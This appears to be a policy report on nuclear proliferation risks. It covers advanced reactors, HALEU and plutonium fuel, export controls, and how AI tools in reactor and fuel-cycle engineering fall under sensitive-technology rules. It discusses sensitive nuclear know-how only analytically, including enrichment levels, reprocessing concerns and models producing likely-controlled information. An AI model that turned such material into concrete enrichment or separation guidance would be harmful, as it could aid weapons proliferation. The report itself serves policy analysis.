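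Research reactors are designed to produce plenty of neutrons where scientists can use them to test materials or make medical isotopes. Most are small, and they generate no electricity, but they can make plutonium. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor.

The fuel in research reactors is a separate concern, because many of them originally ran on highly enriched uranium. The United States and Japan have spent more than three decades converting Japanese research reactors to less enriched fuel, according to *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the U.S. Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The replacement is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. In March 2026, Japan also sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of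 HALEU from a research facility it had shut down.

Natural-uranium reactors appeal to countries that do not want to depend on foreign enrichment. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that the reactor must waste very few neutrons. It needs a moderator (a material that slows neutrons) that absorbs hardly any of them. Heavy water and very pure graphite both qualify, which is why the trigger list includes them.

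Reactors that run on natural uranium remove one reason to build an enrichment plant, but they also let a state make plutonium without first mastering enrichment or finding a foreign fuel supplier. Some of them, including CANDU, can also refuel while running, so inspectors cannot simply seal the vessel between shutdowns and have to monitor the fuel as it moves.

### Fast reactors that breed plutonium

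Unlike most reactors, fast reactors do not slow their neutrons down. Designers choose them mainly to get more energy from each tonne of uranium. Spare neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. A breeder makes more plutonium than it consumes, but a fast reactor with a different core can consume more than it makes, so knowing that a reactor is fast is not enough to judge how serious a proliferation concern it is.

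Breeding is of little use unless somebody separates the new plutonium. A country that commits to breeders therefore has a civil reason to build a reprocessing plant, which matters more for proliferation than anything inside the reactor. The NSG guidelines apply their general conditions to the reactor and the much stricter paragraph 6 to the reprocessing plant. US law is less clear, because it defines a production reactor by its main purpose and a breeder that generates electricity has two purposes.

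China is building up this kind of fuel cycle. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) reports, based on Chinese sources, that the second of two large breeders in Fujian province probably began trial operation in autumn 2026. China has not announced it. Thermal images from October fit a running reactor, but the two units share a cooling-water outlet, so the outlet's temperature alone cannot show which one is producing the heat. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China has no treaty obligation to put the reactors under safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on evidence of this kind.

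### Molten-salt reactors that process their own fuel

In many molten-salt reactors, the fuel is part of a hot liquid salt that flows through the core and carries away the heat, rather than a solid rod. Designers like this because the reactor can run at low pressure and take on fresh fuel without stopping. Some designs include equipment that cleans the salt on site to remove fission products, which absorb neutrons and gradually spoil the fuel.

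Equipment at a reactor site that removes fission products from used fuel does part of what a reprocessing plant does. Its sensitivity depends on what it separates. Removing only waste gases leaves the plutonium and uranium mixed with most of the other fission products. If the equipment separates out the uranium or plutonium, it is a small reprocessing plant, even if the developer calls it something else.

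Liquid fuel also changes the inspectors' job. At a light-water reactor, they can count fuel assemblies, read serial numbers and check seals. At a molten-salt reactor, they have to measure nuclear material in a moving liquid whose composition keeps changing, which is closer to the accounting problem at a reprocessing plant.

The reactor comes under the reactor entry on the trigger list, while equipment especially designed or prepared to separate plutonium or uranium from used fuel comes under reprocessing. One design can therefore contain both kinds of technology. The Department of Energy recognises no minimum amount of controlled technology, so a single chapter on fuel separation could need case-by-case approval even if the exporter could send the rest of the design to an approved country without applying.

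### The dispute over HALEU

Most non-light-water reactors under development need HALEU, in quantities from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes (Lyman, 2025, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*). Designers want it because it allows smaller reactors that run longer between refuellings. Many designs use uranium enriched to almost 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. The fuel for TerraPower's Natrium fast reactor will average 18.5 percent uranium-235, and the fuel for Oklo's Aurora reactor will reach 19.75 percent (Maize, *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*).

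Enriching HALEU to weapons grade takes less separative work than enriching ordinary fuel. Fresh HALEU also lacks the radiation that helps protect used fuel.

In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues, including Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that the 20 percent line is too high. They maintained that some uranium below the line is usable in weapons, and that one reactor's fuel might be enough for a weapon if its owner misused it.

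Much of their case is historical. In 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was deciding what fuel to export for foreign research reactors, it used studies from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to assess which uranium could be used in weapons. It concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was not usable in any quantity, and that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, provided the quantities were small. Later US security rules kept the 20 percent threshold but dropped the limit on quantity.

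The reasons for that change are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger in HALEU because only research reactors used it, and because their industry advisers expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, which is far more attractive for weapons. If this is right, the 20 percent line was reasonable for small shipments, but nobody reconsidered it when developers began planning for tonnes of HALEU.

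The article called for a new review by weapons-laboratory experts, with independent experts checking the results. In the meantime, it proposed keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment. For reactors using significant quantities of more highly enriched fuel, it recommended Category I protection, the standard for weapons-usable material, which requires guards to prevent theft. HALEU currently gets at most Category II protection, which aims to detect theft early.

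The article argues that control over material has become more important because computational tools that help with weapons design have spread around the world. On that view, a government that expects design knowledge to leak should be especially reluctant to let large stocks of HALEU become routine.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the argument in an open letter. It wrote that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It considered a HALEU weapon highly complex to engineer, and impossible with certain types of fuel. The society objected to the United States changing an international threshold by itself, and to the article recommending a limit before the review the article called for had taken place. It also called the article's claim that some countries would be "only days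 away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported.

The society's objection to "days" is fair, because that figure assumes a state has already made every other preparation. But in January 2025 three of the article's authors replied that the existing standards date from a time when HALEU was used in small quantities for research reactors. The society's good 60-year record with small quantities is therefore poor evidence about reactors that each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The three authors also wrote that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, so the United States could tighten protection at home without waiting for an international agreement.

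Both sides wanted NNSA to assess the risk. Jill Hruby, then its administrator, replied that the agency was completing plans to commission a study from the National Academies (Hruby, 2025, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). She added that NNSA had itself regularly evaluated HALEU, but that its reports were largely classified. NNSA does not appear to have since announced that the study has begun.

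Meanwhile, the government has kept expanding the HALEU supply. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) describes a third round of conditional commitments, for a NASA mission to Mars and a very small reactor for the US Air Force. NNSA argues that HALEU helps nonproliferation by reducing dependence on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. That is true when a research reactor switches from highly enriched uranium to HALEU, but a power reactor that uses HALEU where an older design would have used 5 percent fuel raises the enrichment level instead of lowering it.

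### Plutonium fuel and the return of recycling

Some advanced reactors could use plutonium fuel instead of waiting for scarce HALEU, but someone has to handle separated plutonium before it goes into the reactor. The NSG asks suppliers to exercise restraint in transferring the material, and Part 810 requires case-by-case approval for sharing the technology to make the fuel.

For years the United States diluted its surplus plutonium and buried it in New Mexico. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to most of that work and the start of a programme to turn the plutonium into fuel. By June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was negotiating with five companies, including Oklo and Flibe Energy, over nearly 20 tonnes of it. The companies would pay for their own processing plants and have to submit detailed plans for safety, security and safeguards. The department promised legally binding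 safeguards and strict independent oversight.

Critics doubt that the oversight will be strict enough. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* that Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-wrote the *Science* article, said he would worry less if he trusted the government to impose the right standards. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has backed Oklo and used to chair it.

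Giving US companies plutonium poses a more immediate risk of theft than of proliferation, because the United States already has nuclear weapons. The risk of proliferation abroad would come later, if US companies learned to make plutonium fuel and then tried to sell reactors that depend on it. The US government would also find it harder to persuade other countries that they don't need to separate plutonium.

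The policy extends beyond the surplus stock. In November 2026 the department chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for research on transuranic fuel, which contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium (World Nuclear News, *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding*, 2026).

The department also wants to put enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and waste disposal together on "innovation campuses". In its request to the states (2026), it asked for sites with enough land for all of these and for advanced reactor testing, and suggested that the campuses could support exports of reactors, fuels and related technologies. Five states signed preliminary agreements in July 2026. Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma have since moved on to drafting host agreements, according to Patel (2026), in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*.

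Putting everything on one site would reduce the transport of dangerous material and leave guards with fewer places to protect. It would also bring reactor engineers into daily contact with people who do enrichment and reprocessing. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export, so the site's operator would have to keep some colleagues out of each other's files and meetings.

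### Whether US export rules fit the new reactors

The US rules for exporting nuclear equipment developed around light-water reactors. In August 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a working group to find out whether the rules would fail to cover newer designs. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Preparations for the Export of Advanced Reactors* describes the group's method and results.

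The group looked for mature designs whose developers might be ready to export within five to ten years. It found fourteen, of five types:

- high-temperature gas-cooled reactors
- sodium-cooled fast reactors
- high-temperature reactors that use fluoride salt as a coolant
- molten-salt reactors
- small reactors that remove heat through sealed pipes

It then picked one or two designs of each type and gave each type to a small team with at least one technical expert and one licensing expert. The technical expert listed the components, the fuel, and the cladding (the casing that holds the fuel). The licensing expert checked each item against the export rules.

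The teams found no major gaps in the rules, which cover reactors of any type. A catch-all clause also covers any unlisted component especially designed or prepared for a reactor. The commission keeps its equipment list illustrative so that it can regulate new technology without constant amendments and avoid giving proliferators a shopping list.

The group did find wording that might confuse exporters. The list mentioned cladding only as zirconium tubes, although developers are working on other materials and shapes. It did not mention salt made for use as a coolant, which the group thought the catch-all clause already covered. Exporters could also read the entry on refuelling machines as covering only those for CANDU-type reactors and not, for example, machines that handle the fuel pebbles in some gas-cooled designs. The group recommended clarifying all three.

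The group also recommended keeping advanced reactors at the strictest level of review, under which the commissioners must approve an export and the executive branch must find that it would not harm US security. It reasoned that the technology was still new and could raise significant policy questions.

These findings cover whether the NRC has the authority to control the equipment, but do not establish that inspectors could safeguard the reactors. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) notes that the group was not specifically instructed to look at safeguards. The published findings also do not cover where salt coolant equipment ends and fuel processing begins, which is the harder question about some molten-salt designs.

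The review also did not cover design knowledge, which the Department of Energy controls. This knowledge often leaves the country before equipment does. According to the National Academies, a US company needs Part 810 authorization at the start of a sale, whereas the other licences can come later. Reactor exports require a formal cooperation agreement between the two governments, but sharing reactor technology does not. In 2019 the Secretary of Energy authorized US companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, which had no such agreement.

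### What "proliferation resistance" can mean

Developers often describe their reactors as proliferation-resistant. The term can mean that a reactor makes less plutonium, that its used fuel is harder to process, or that the host country has fewer chances to remove the fuel. A designer cannot always achieve all of these. A sealed core that runs for many years gives the host few chances to handle fuel, but it may need to start with uranium enriched to a higher level.

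In 2026 NNSA began offering US companies help with proliferation resistance, which it describes as minimizing the production and potential diversion of weapons-usable material while maintaining or improving a reactor's performance. Its example is a core optimized to make less plutonium. An engineer could use similar calculations to look for a core that makes more plutonium.

The agency had already helped ten companies with safeguards by design, which makes a plant easier to inspect, and security by design, which makes it harder to attack or steal from. Planning early for an IAEA camera can save money, because drilling a hole for it in the wall of a finished nuclear plant can cost more than $100,000.

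The main objection to relying on proliferation-resistant designs is that the buyer controls the reactor. Its engineers can change the fuel, run the plant differently or use what they have learned to build something else. A design feature can make misuse slower, more expensive or easier to notice, but someone still has to be watching for it. The National Academies note that companies that consider safeguards during design must still follow the existing international rules, which are the same for old and new types of reactor.

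The features are still useful. Less plutonium in the used fuel means less for inspectors to account for, and a conspicuous modification gives other governments more time to respond, although neither addresses the uranium route.

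## What AI design tools produce and which side of the line it falls on

The control lists apply to information regardless of who or what produced it, so classifying AI output as sensitive or non-sensitive requires examining each tool's inputs and outputs.

The US government funds much of this work and wants it done quickly. Regulators now have at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research with AI. The largest award went to Prometheus, an Idaho National Laboratory project meant to halve reactor development times and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

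### Fuel layouts

Engineers have to decide which fuel goes where in a reactor core. A poor arrangement wastes fuel or concentrates too much power in one spot. Engineers have used machine learning on this problem for years, mostly to replace slow simulations with fast approximations. They usually want to lower fuel costs within certain limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) lists those limits as economics, safety standards and safeguards.

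In *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead trained a very small language model to write fuel layouts as strings of symbols. Each string describes a 17-by-17 grid of ordinary fuel rods, rods containing a neutron absorber, and empty channels. All 10,000 layouts in the training data had exactly 16 absorber rods.

The researchers then had the model generate new layouts and ran each one through OpenMC, a program that simulates neutrons. They scored each layout on how evenly it spread the power and how close its chain reaction came to a chosen strength, then used the scores to train the model further. The number of absorber rods did not directly affect the score, but the model moved away from 16, and its best layouts had between 28 and 35.

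The researchers checked the ten best layouts by simulating them again with many more neutrons, and all ten stayed close to the target. They also ran a random search limited to between 20 and 40 absorber rods, and it found layouts just as good. The model was still more reliable, with about 20 percent of its unselected layouts hitting the target, compared with 5 percent for the random search. But most of what the model had learned was how many absorber rods to use.

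This is ordinary reactor technology, and limited in scope, since the simulation covered one flat, endlessly repeating section of fuel and not a whole core. When the researchers removed the chain-reaction target from the score, four of the five runs settled on layouts with no absorber rods. This result matters more for classification, because the software optimizes for whatever goal its user sets and so could also help someone design a production reactor.

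### Agents that set up simulations

To simulate a reactor's cooling system, engineers first need to collect dimensions, materials and operating conditions from drawings and reports and enter them into an input file, which can take days or weeks. In *AutoSAM*, Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that does this work for SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory program that models how heat and coolant move through advanced reactors.

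The user supplies documents, drawings and spreadsheets. The agent extracts the relevant values into a readable intermediate file, which an engineer can correct, and then writes the input file. In tests, the agent modelled a single pipe, a fuel channel, the core of a proposed sodium-cooled fast reactor, and the main loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran at Oak Ridge in the 1960s. All four models ran and behaved as the physics predicts. In the two harder cases, the agent found 45 of the 51 values it needed from text and all 37 it needed from drawings. Its work has not yet been compared systematically with a human analyst's.

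These outputs are ordinary reactor technology, although fast reactors and molten-salt reactors both raise proliferation questions. The outputs describe flow, temperature and pressure, and contain nothing about breeding plutonium or processing the salt. A reactor's type therefore does not reliably show whether a particular file about it is sensitive.

The Prometheus team has also tested agents on design work. *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, 2026) reports that one workflow cut a two-week manual process to about 24 hours. Another let a non-expert design a component, and divide it into the small cells that a simulation needs, at roughly an expert's speed. The slides give no error rates, so we can't tell how accurate the work was. The second result matters more for proliferation because it concerns who can do the work as well as how long it takes.

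### Materials and fuel

In May 2025, fourteen teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent a day trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on nuclear research problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes the results. One team used AI to generate a model that predicts how a material degrades from sound and strain measurements. The model fitted the data well, but the team thought it needed extensive validation. Another team asked for materials that could survive inside a fusion reactor and got a sensible ranking of five known candidates but no new alloy. A third asked about corrosion in molten salt and got a literature review that missed the best recent studies because they were behind paywalls.

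These models are old now, and their failures are little evidence of what current ones can do, but the kinds of output they produced are still typical. General findings about how a metal ages often qualify as basic research, while a specification for the cladding in a particular reactor is reactor technology. Salt corrosion is an area of overlap, because the pipes in a molten-salt reactor and the equipment that cleans its fuel have to withstand similar conditions.

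A fourth team asked which fusion materials would become less radioactive if manufacturers made them from selected isotopes. The answer included some promising materials and some wrong values, but nothing sensitive. Acting on it, however, would require separating isotopes, and the NSG advises governments to protect some of that work as they would uranium enrichment.

Prometheus will also bring AI into fuel fabrication, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Uranium fuel fabrication is non-sensitive technology, but sharing work on plutonium fuel abroad needs case-by-case approval.

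### Licensing documents

The licence application for NuScale's small reactor involved about two million pages, and US regulators spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing it. Because applications can be this large, developers want AI to write as much of the paperwork as possible.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test of a tool from the company Everstar. The tool converted an existing safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into a 208-page draft in the form that the NRC requires. This took a day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. The tool also listed missing information. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert who checked the draft called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning an acceptable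 first draft.

Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a stricter check for a similar tool from Microsoft. The tool compiles documents but does not do the analysis itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft's AI to streamline nuclear licensing*. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the tool write a safety analysis for a reactor test facility that already has an approved one. Experts who had no part in the original would score the new version against it, and Department of Energy staff would later hold a mock review. The evaluators would choose the tool's source material by consulting the approved document and the people who wrote it, which weakens the test because deciding which sources matter is a large part of the job.

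Licensing tools mostly rearrange what engineers have already worked out, so their output is as sensitive as their input. A draft about a gas-cooled reactor is reactor technology. The same software would produce sensitive technology, even without adding any new engineering, if a company gave it the design files of an enrichment plant. This is realistic because Vilim lists the design and licensing of fuel-cycle facilities among the Genesis Mission's goals.

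The mission also aims to turn old nuclear documents into knowledge that machines can use. US laboratories have worked on both reactors and reprocessing for decades, so somebody will have to sort their archives before making them searchable. Even individually harmless documents could be more useful to a proliferator once an AI system can gather related passages from thousands of them.

### Plant control

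Plant-control systems take in sensor readings and produce diagnoses, predictions or commands. Power Magazine reports that the Department of Energy plans to interpret operating data in real time using digital twins, which are software models that follow a real plant as it runs. The Genesis Mission's goal is to automate monitoring and control and reduce staffing while keeping human oversight. Researchers are also developing AI models specifically for plant control, as in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), which uses reactor control as its case study.

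For an ordinary power reactor, operating knowledge falls in the less restricted tier. A control system is also specific to its plant. For example, a model trained to recognize one reactor's normal pump vibrations does not learn how to build the pump.

### Most reactor work starts from an existing design

None of these systems invented a new type of reactor. The grid that Lee and colleagues used is a standard pattern in licensed light-water reactors. Slides published by the NRC list a licence renewal for a small reactor at Idaho State University among Idaho's pilot cases for licensing tools. Prometheus will use X-energy's existing reactor and fuel designs as its main technical platform, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

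Not all of these designs are licensed, but people had chosen the fuel, coolant and general arrangement before AI became involved. AI speeds up the work of refining, documenting or running reactors whose proliferation risks governments can already assess. That could still matter if it leads to many more reactors in many more countries, but it doesn't move the reactors from the non-sensitive to the sensitive side of the line.

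### Used-fuel separation and enrichment

AI work becomes sensitive mainly in the fuel cycle. SHINE, a US fusion and medical isotope company, leads a Genesis project to help engineers design processes for recycling used fuel. The inputs include Argonne's existing recycling models, and the output would be a range of process designs with a record of how the software weighed performance, product quality and waste. SHINE (2026) announced the project in August and has not reported results.

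In a second project, Argonne, Case Western Reserve University and the reactor company Oklo are building a digital twin of part of a recycling process and training it on Argonne's experimental data. AI agents will look for anomalies and write regulatory documents, according to Case Western Reserve University (2026). Other agents do the same tasks for reactors, but the tasks become sensitive here because the plant does reprocessing.

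Calling a process "recycling" does not change its category, and neither does deciding to avoid the most dangerous product, although that can reduce the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *Argonne to work with Shine on cost-effective recycling technology* reports that an Argonne scientist working with SHINE said it was important to develop a process that "doesn't produce a pure plutonium stream".

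SHINE also shows how knowledge from medicine can reach the sensitive side. The company says its recycling programme uses the process chemistry of its medical isotope plant, and it wants to combine operating data from its commercial radiochemistry with AI. Part 810 already draws a line within medical isotope production for this sort of reason. An AI system trained on a medical plant's records could fall on either side of that line, depending on what the records contain.

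The clearest public case in enrichment is Centrus Energy, which is using Palantir software to expand its Ohio plant. The software connects the company's classified and unclassified systems and uses AI in engineering, manufacturing, supply management and regulatory compliance. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Partners with Palantir to Drive Cost Savings and Unlock Operational Efficiencies* (2026) puts the potential savings at nearly $300 million. The company's estimate comes from less than two months of work and concerns money and schedules.

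Much of what such a system produces may be routine, such as a delivery schedule or a list of late invoices. But any specific information it generates about making enrichment equipment is sensitive, and some of it may be Restricted Data.

AI can also help guard this material. SHINE has joined a project led by GE Vernova to measure nuclear material in real time as it moves through a recycling plant, and SHINE presents it as a way to build in safeguards from the start. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, a webinar planned for October 2026, was to cover this kind of monitoring and the risks of relying on AI for it. A monitoring system needs detailed information about how the plant normally runs to recognise a suspicious loss, and that information could still be reprocessing technology even though the system is meant to prevent proliferation.

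The table sorts these kinds of output by the information they contain.

| AI output | What it contains | List category | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel layouts (Lee and colleagues) | Positions of fuel and absorbers | Reactors | Ordinary, unless the goal is to make plutonium |
| Simulation input files (Abulawi and colleagues) | Dimensions, flows and temperatures | Reactors | Ordinary |
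| Reactor licensing drafts (Department of Energy) | Existing design and safety information | Reactors | Ordinary |
| Plant control | Diagnoses and operating commands | Reactors | Ordinary |
| Structural materials (Almeldein and colleagues) | Rankings and predictions of wear | Reactors, if specific to a listed component | Ordinary, with overlap in salt corrosion |
| Fuel fabrication (Idaho National Laboratory) | Manufacturing methods and plant designs | Fuel fabrication | Ordinary for uranium, overlap for plutonium |
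| Isotopes for medicine and materials | Separation or recovery methods | Depends on the process | Overlap |
| Searchable archives (Vilim) | Old documents from many fields | Depends on the document | Overlap |
| Used-fuel recycling (SHINE) | Process designs and plant models | Reprocessing | Sensitive |
| Monitoring of recycling plants (SHINE) | Material flows and normal operation | Reprocessing | Sensitive |
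| Building and running enrichment plants (Centrus Energy) | Manufacturing and operating data | Enrichment | Sensitive, and partly classified |

### What general methods carry across

The same few methods are used in both sensitive and non-sensitive nuclear technology. Neutron transport codes, for example, calculate how neutrons move through matter, using measured probabilities that a nucleus will absorb a neutron, scatter it or split. Reactor designers use these codes to predict power, and operators of enrichment and reprocessing plants need them to make sure stored material cannot start a chain reaction by accident. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that AI agents now set up and run such simulations for reactors, radiation shielding and medical physics.

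These codes leave out most of what a sensitive plant does, because neither enrichment nor reprocessing depends on a chain reaction. Even a perfect model of neutrons in a power reactor contains no method for making enrichment equipment or separating plutonium.

Optimization is even more general. Lee and colleagues used the same approach to choose conditions for an ordinary organic chemical reaction, and it worked. The method carried over, but the knowledge had to come from new data, so they trained a separate model on measurements from 3,955 reactions instead of reusing the reactor model.

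AutoSAM divides in a similar way. Its tools for reading documents and spreadsheets would work with any simulation program, while the parts that write and check input files need adapting to each one. Materials models can also be reused across industries, but their accuracy is limited by the measurements they are based on, and data about one metal in one environment may be useless for a different metal or environment.

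*AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) bases a policy proposal on this distinction. It examines how AI might affect the production of nuclear material and groups the uses into spotting anomalies, optimizing processes and discovering new methods. According to the paper, industry could readily adapt tools of the first two kinds if it had data from the relevant machines. Automated discovery was at an early stage but had the most potential. The paper argues that governments should control sensitive data and computing infrastructure rather than algorithms, because algorithms are open source and available worldwide.

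Later evidence supports the argument about data. Both US recycling projects depend on Argonne's models or measurements, and SHINE considers its operating records an advantage. The case for targeting computing infrastructure is weaker, because the chips and cloud services that could help a weapons programme also serve nearly every other industry.

The distinction between algorithms and data is also less clear than it was in 2023. A company can train a model on restricted records and then share only the model. A government that controlled the records but treated the model as just an algorithm would leave some of what it wanted to protect uncontrolled.

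### Simulation codes as a precedent

Governments have not followed a single rule when releasing software that is useful for both sensitive and non-sensitive nuclear work. MCNP, a neutron transport code from Los Alamos, and SCALE, a set of nuclear codes from Oak Ridge, are available only under export-control terms, and applicants need a licence. SAM is also closed-source and licensed. OpenMC does much of the same neutron physics as MCNP, but anyone can download, read and change it.

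A restricted code differs from an open one in its software, supporting data and long record of comparison with experiments, since the basic equations are in textbooks. Engineers use that record to judge how far to trust the code's results, and it is hard to reproduce. Users of an open code can build up a similar record in public by testing it, so restriction delays wider access to an equivalent code and gives some knowledge of who the users are.

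This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that people have long been able to gain general competence in reactor physics without a licence. If an agent writes an input file for OpenMC, a public program still simulates the neutrons. The agent makes that program more convenient to use, which may help someone without training, but it does not give the user access to a restricted tool.

It makes sense to treat an AI agent for a restricted code as part of the restricted package, even if the language model inside it is sold to the public. Abulawi and colleagues gave their agent for SAM, one such code, the user guide and theory manual to search as it works. Copying the whole system to an unlicensed user would therefore give that user the manuals too.

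The precedent is limited because a language model that is good at programming can write a new simulation from published equations, even if a distributor refuses to hand over MCNP. The new code would lack MCNP's testing, so a careful engineer would not trust it for a licence application, but someone exploring an idea might not need that much confidence.

### Does reactor competence bring sensitive competence with it?

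A general-purpose model that gets better at reactor engineering might also get better at enrichment and reprocessing, without anyone intending it. If so, developers could not offer help with reactors without also creating the ability to help with enrichment and reprocessing, and the line between sensitive and non-sensitive technology would matter much less for AI than for exports.

The best evidence for this is how the US programme works. Vilim describes Prometheus as one platform for both reactors and fuel-cycle facilities, with shared agents and data so that progress in one area strengthens the others. SHINE will contribute recycling data to it and get early access to its tools. The people building these systems evidently expect a good deal to carry over between reactors and fuel-cycle facilities. According to Power Magazine, the Department of Energy describes AI in much the same terms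 for commercial nuclear power and for NNSA, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, saying it should shorten the cycle between design, production and operation.

However, they expect to share mainly the ability to read documents, run software and keep track of changes. A model could have all these abilities without having any specific information about separating plutonium. SHINE's contribution of data suggests that the platform needs information from the sensitive side to be of much use there.

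At the Oak Ridge workshop, by contrast, teams that tried to use SCALE, MCNP and other restricted codes could not get working input files from the models, despite extensive prompting. The models could discuss reactor physics fluently and outline a plan for combining several simulations, but this general knowledge did not give them command of particular tools even within reactor engineering. It seems unlikely to have given them command of a different field.

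That evidence is weaker than it appears. The teams had one day and used models from early 2025. No team got production-ready code for anything, and several had trouble with ordinary Python, so the failures may reflect poor programming as much as missing nuclear knowledge. Models have since become much better at programming.

AutoSAM helps to separate the two explanations. Abulawi and colleagues attribute language models' poor performance on specialist codes to a lack of relevant training data rather than an inherent lack of ability. Their agent produced working SAM models when they gave it SAM's manuals, instructions and purpose-built tools. All four test cases used the complete system, so the results do not show how much each part contributed. But they suggest that a capable model can quickly become competent in a narrow technical area once it has the right documents.

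This makes the simple form of the by-product claim less plausible. Practice with reactors does not seem to supply the missing information about enrichment or reprocessing, but it may still produce an agent that can make good use of that information if a user obtains it elsewhere, and some of it is already in textbooks.

A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one with extra training in reactor engineering and one without, on sensitive tasks in a secure setting. None of the studies above did this. Finding that newer models are better at both subjects would not settle the question, because better reasoning, programming and chemistry would improve performance in both even without any training on reactors.

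## Whether the law reaches what an AI system writes

If a general-purpose model can become competent in a narrow nuclear field once it has the right documents, regulators have to consider its answers as well as the documents. Governments wrote export law for people who send each other drawings and advice. To decide whether that law applies to a model's answer, a lawyer would ask, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, whether the answer is the kind of information the lists control, whether it is exempt, whether anyone has transferred it, and who is responsible for the transfer.

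### Content, not authorship

The lists define technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's 2025 article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest argument that such definitions cover AI output. It concerns two other sets of US rules that also define information by its function, the State Department's on military technology and the Commerce Department's on dual-use technology. The article also appeals to the purpose of the rules, arguing that a missile schematic does the same harm whether it appears in a leaked file or a chat window.

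Both arguments also apply to nuclear technology, because the NSG guidelines and Part 810 use nearly the same definition. They apply to technical assistance as well. A model that answers follow-up questions and corrects a user's mistakes is doing what a consultant does, even if no single reply would count as a blueprint.

Models can already produce controlled information, at least in military fields. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who used to classify such items for the State Department, and asked models from four leading US developers plain questions. According to Just Security, every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled. The institute did not try to get around the models' safeguards, and it did not build a way to check whether the answers were right.

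Accuracy also matters legally, because information is hard to describe as "required" for making a component if following it would produce one that fails. A plausible but wrong specification may therefore fall outside the definition, but only an expert could tell that it was wrong. Engineers also make mistakes in their documents, though they have often built what they describe. A cautious licensing officer would probably treat a plausible AI-written specification as controlled, but a prosecutor might struggle to prove that it was.

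### New combinations of public facts

The exemption for public information probably covers much of what AI models write, because companies train them largely on public text. Just Security gives three reasons why it does not cover everything. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some rules count information as public only if it came out through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

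The first reason is the most important for nuclear technology. Suppose a model takes one fact from each of a dozen papers and works out a design that appears in none of them. Although every fact is public, nobody has made the design available without restrictions, so the NSG's exemption is most naturally read as not covering it. It is easier to argue under Part 810 that a combination of public facts is itself public, because the rule no longer requires explanations of public information to be public too.

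The US exemption for research depends on whether the user means to publish, which a model's developer can't see. A university team that planned to publish an AI-generated reactor improvement could rely on the exemption, but a company that asked the same question, got identical text and kept it as a trade secret could not.

### When an answer counts as a transfer

The easy case is when a user in another country prompts a US-hosted model and gets controlled information back, because the information has crossed a border, as it would in an email. Under the US rules on sharing technology with foreign employees, the same answer could also count as an export when the user is a foreign engineer in Idaho. UK government guidance bases British controls on the recipient's location, not nationality, except in limited circumstances involving UK persons overseas. It also treats access to controlled technology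 from overseas as an export.

Files that nobody has opened are a harder case. Canada issued its first guidance on cloud services in November 2025. According to Cassels' *Export Controls on Software, Transfers in the Cloud, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company that stores controlled technology abroad has disclosed it if there is a "reasonable possibility" that someone outside Canada could examine it. The chance must be more than remote but need not be even, and officials don't have to prove that anyone looked. Encryption helps only if nobody abroad has the keys. The US Commerce Department takes nearly the opposite view. It explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something.

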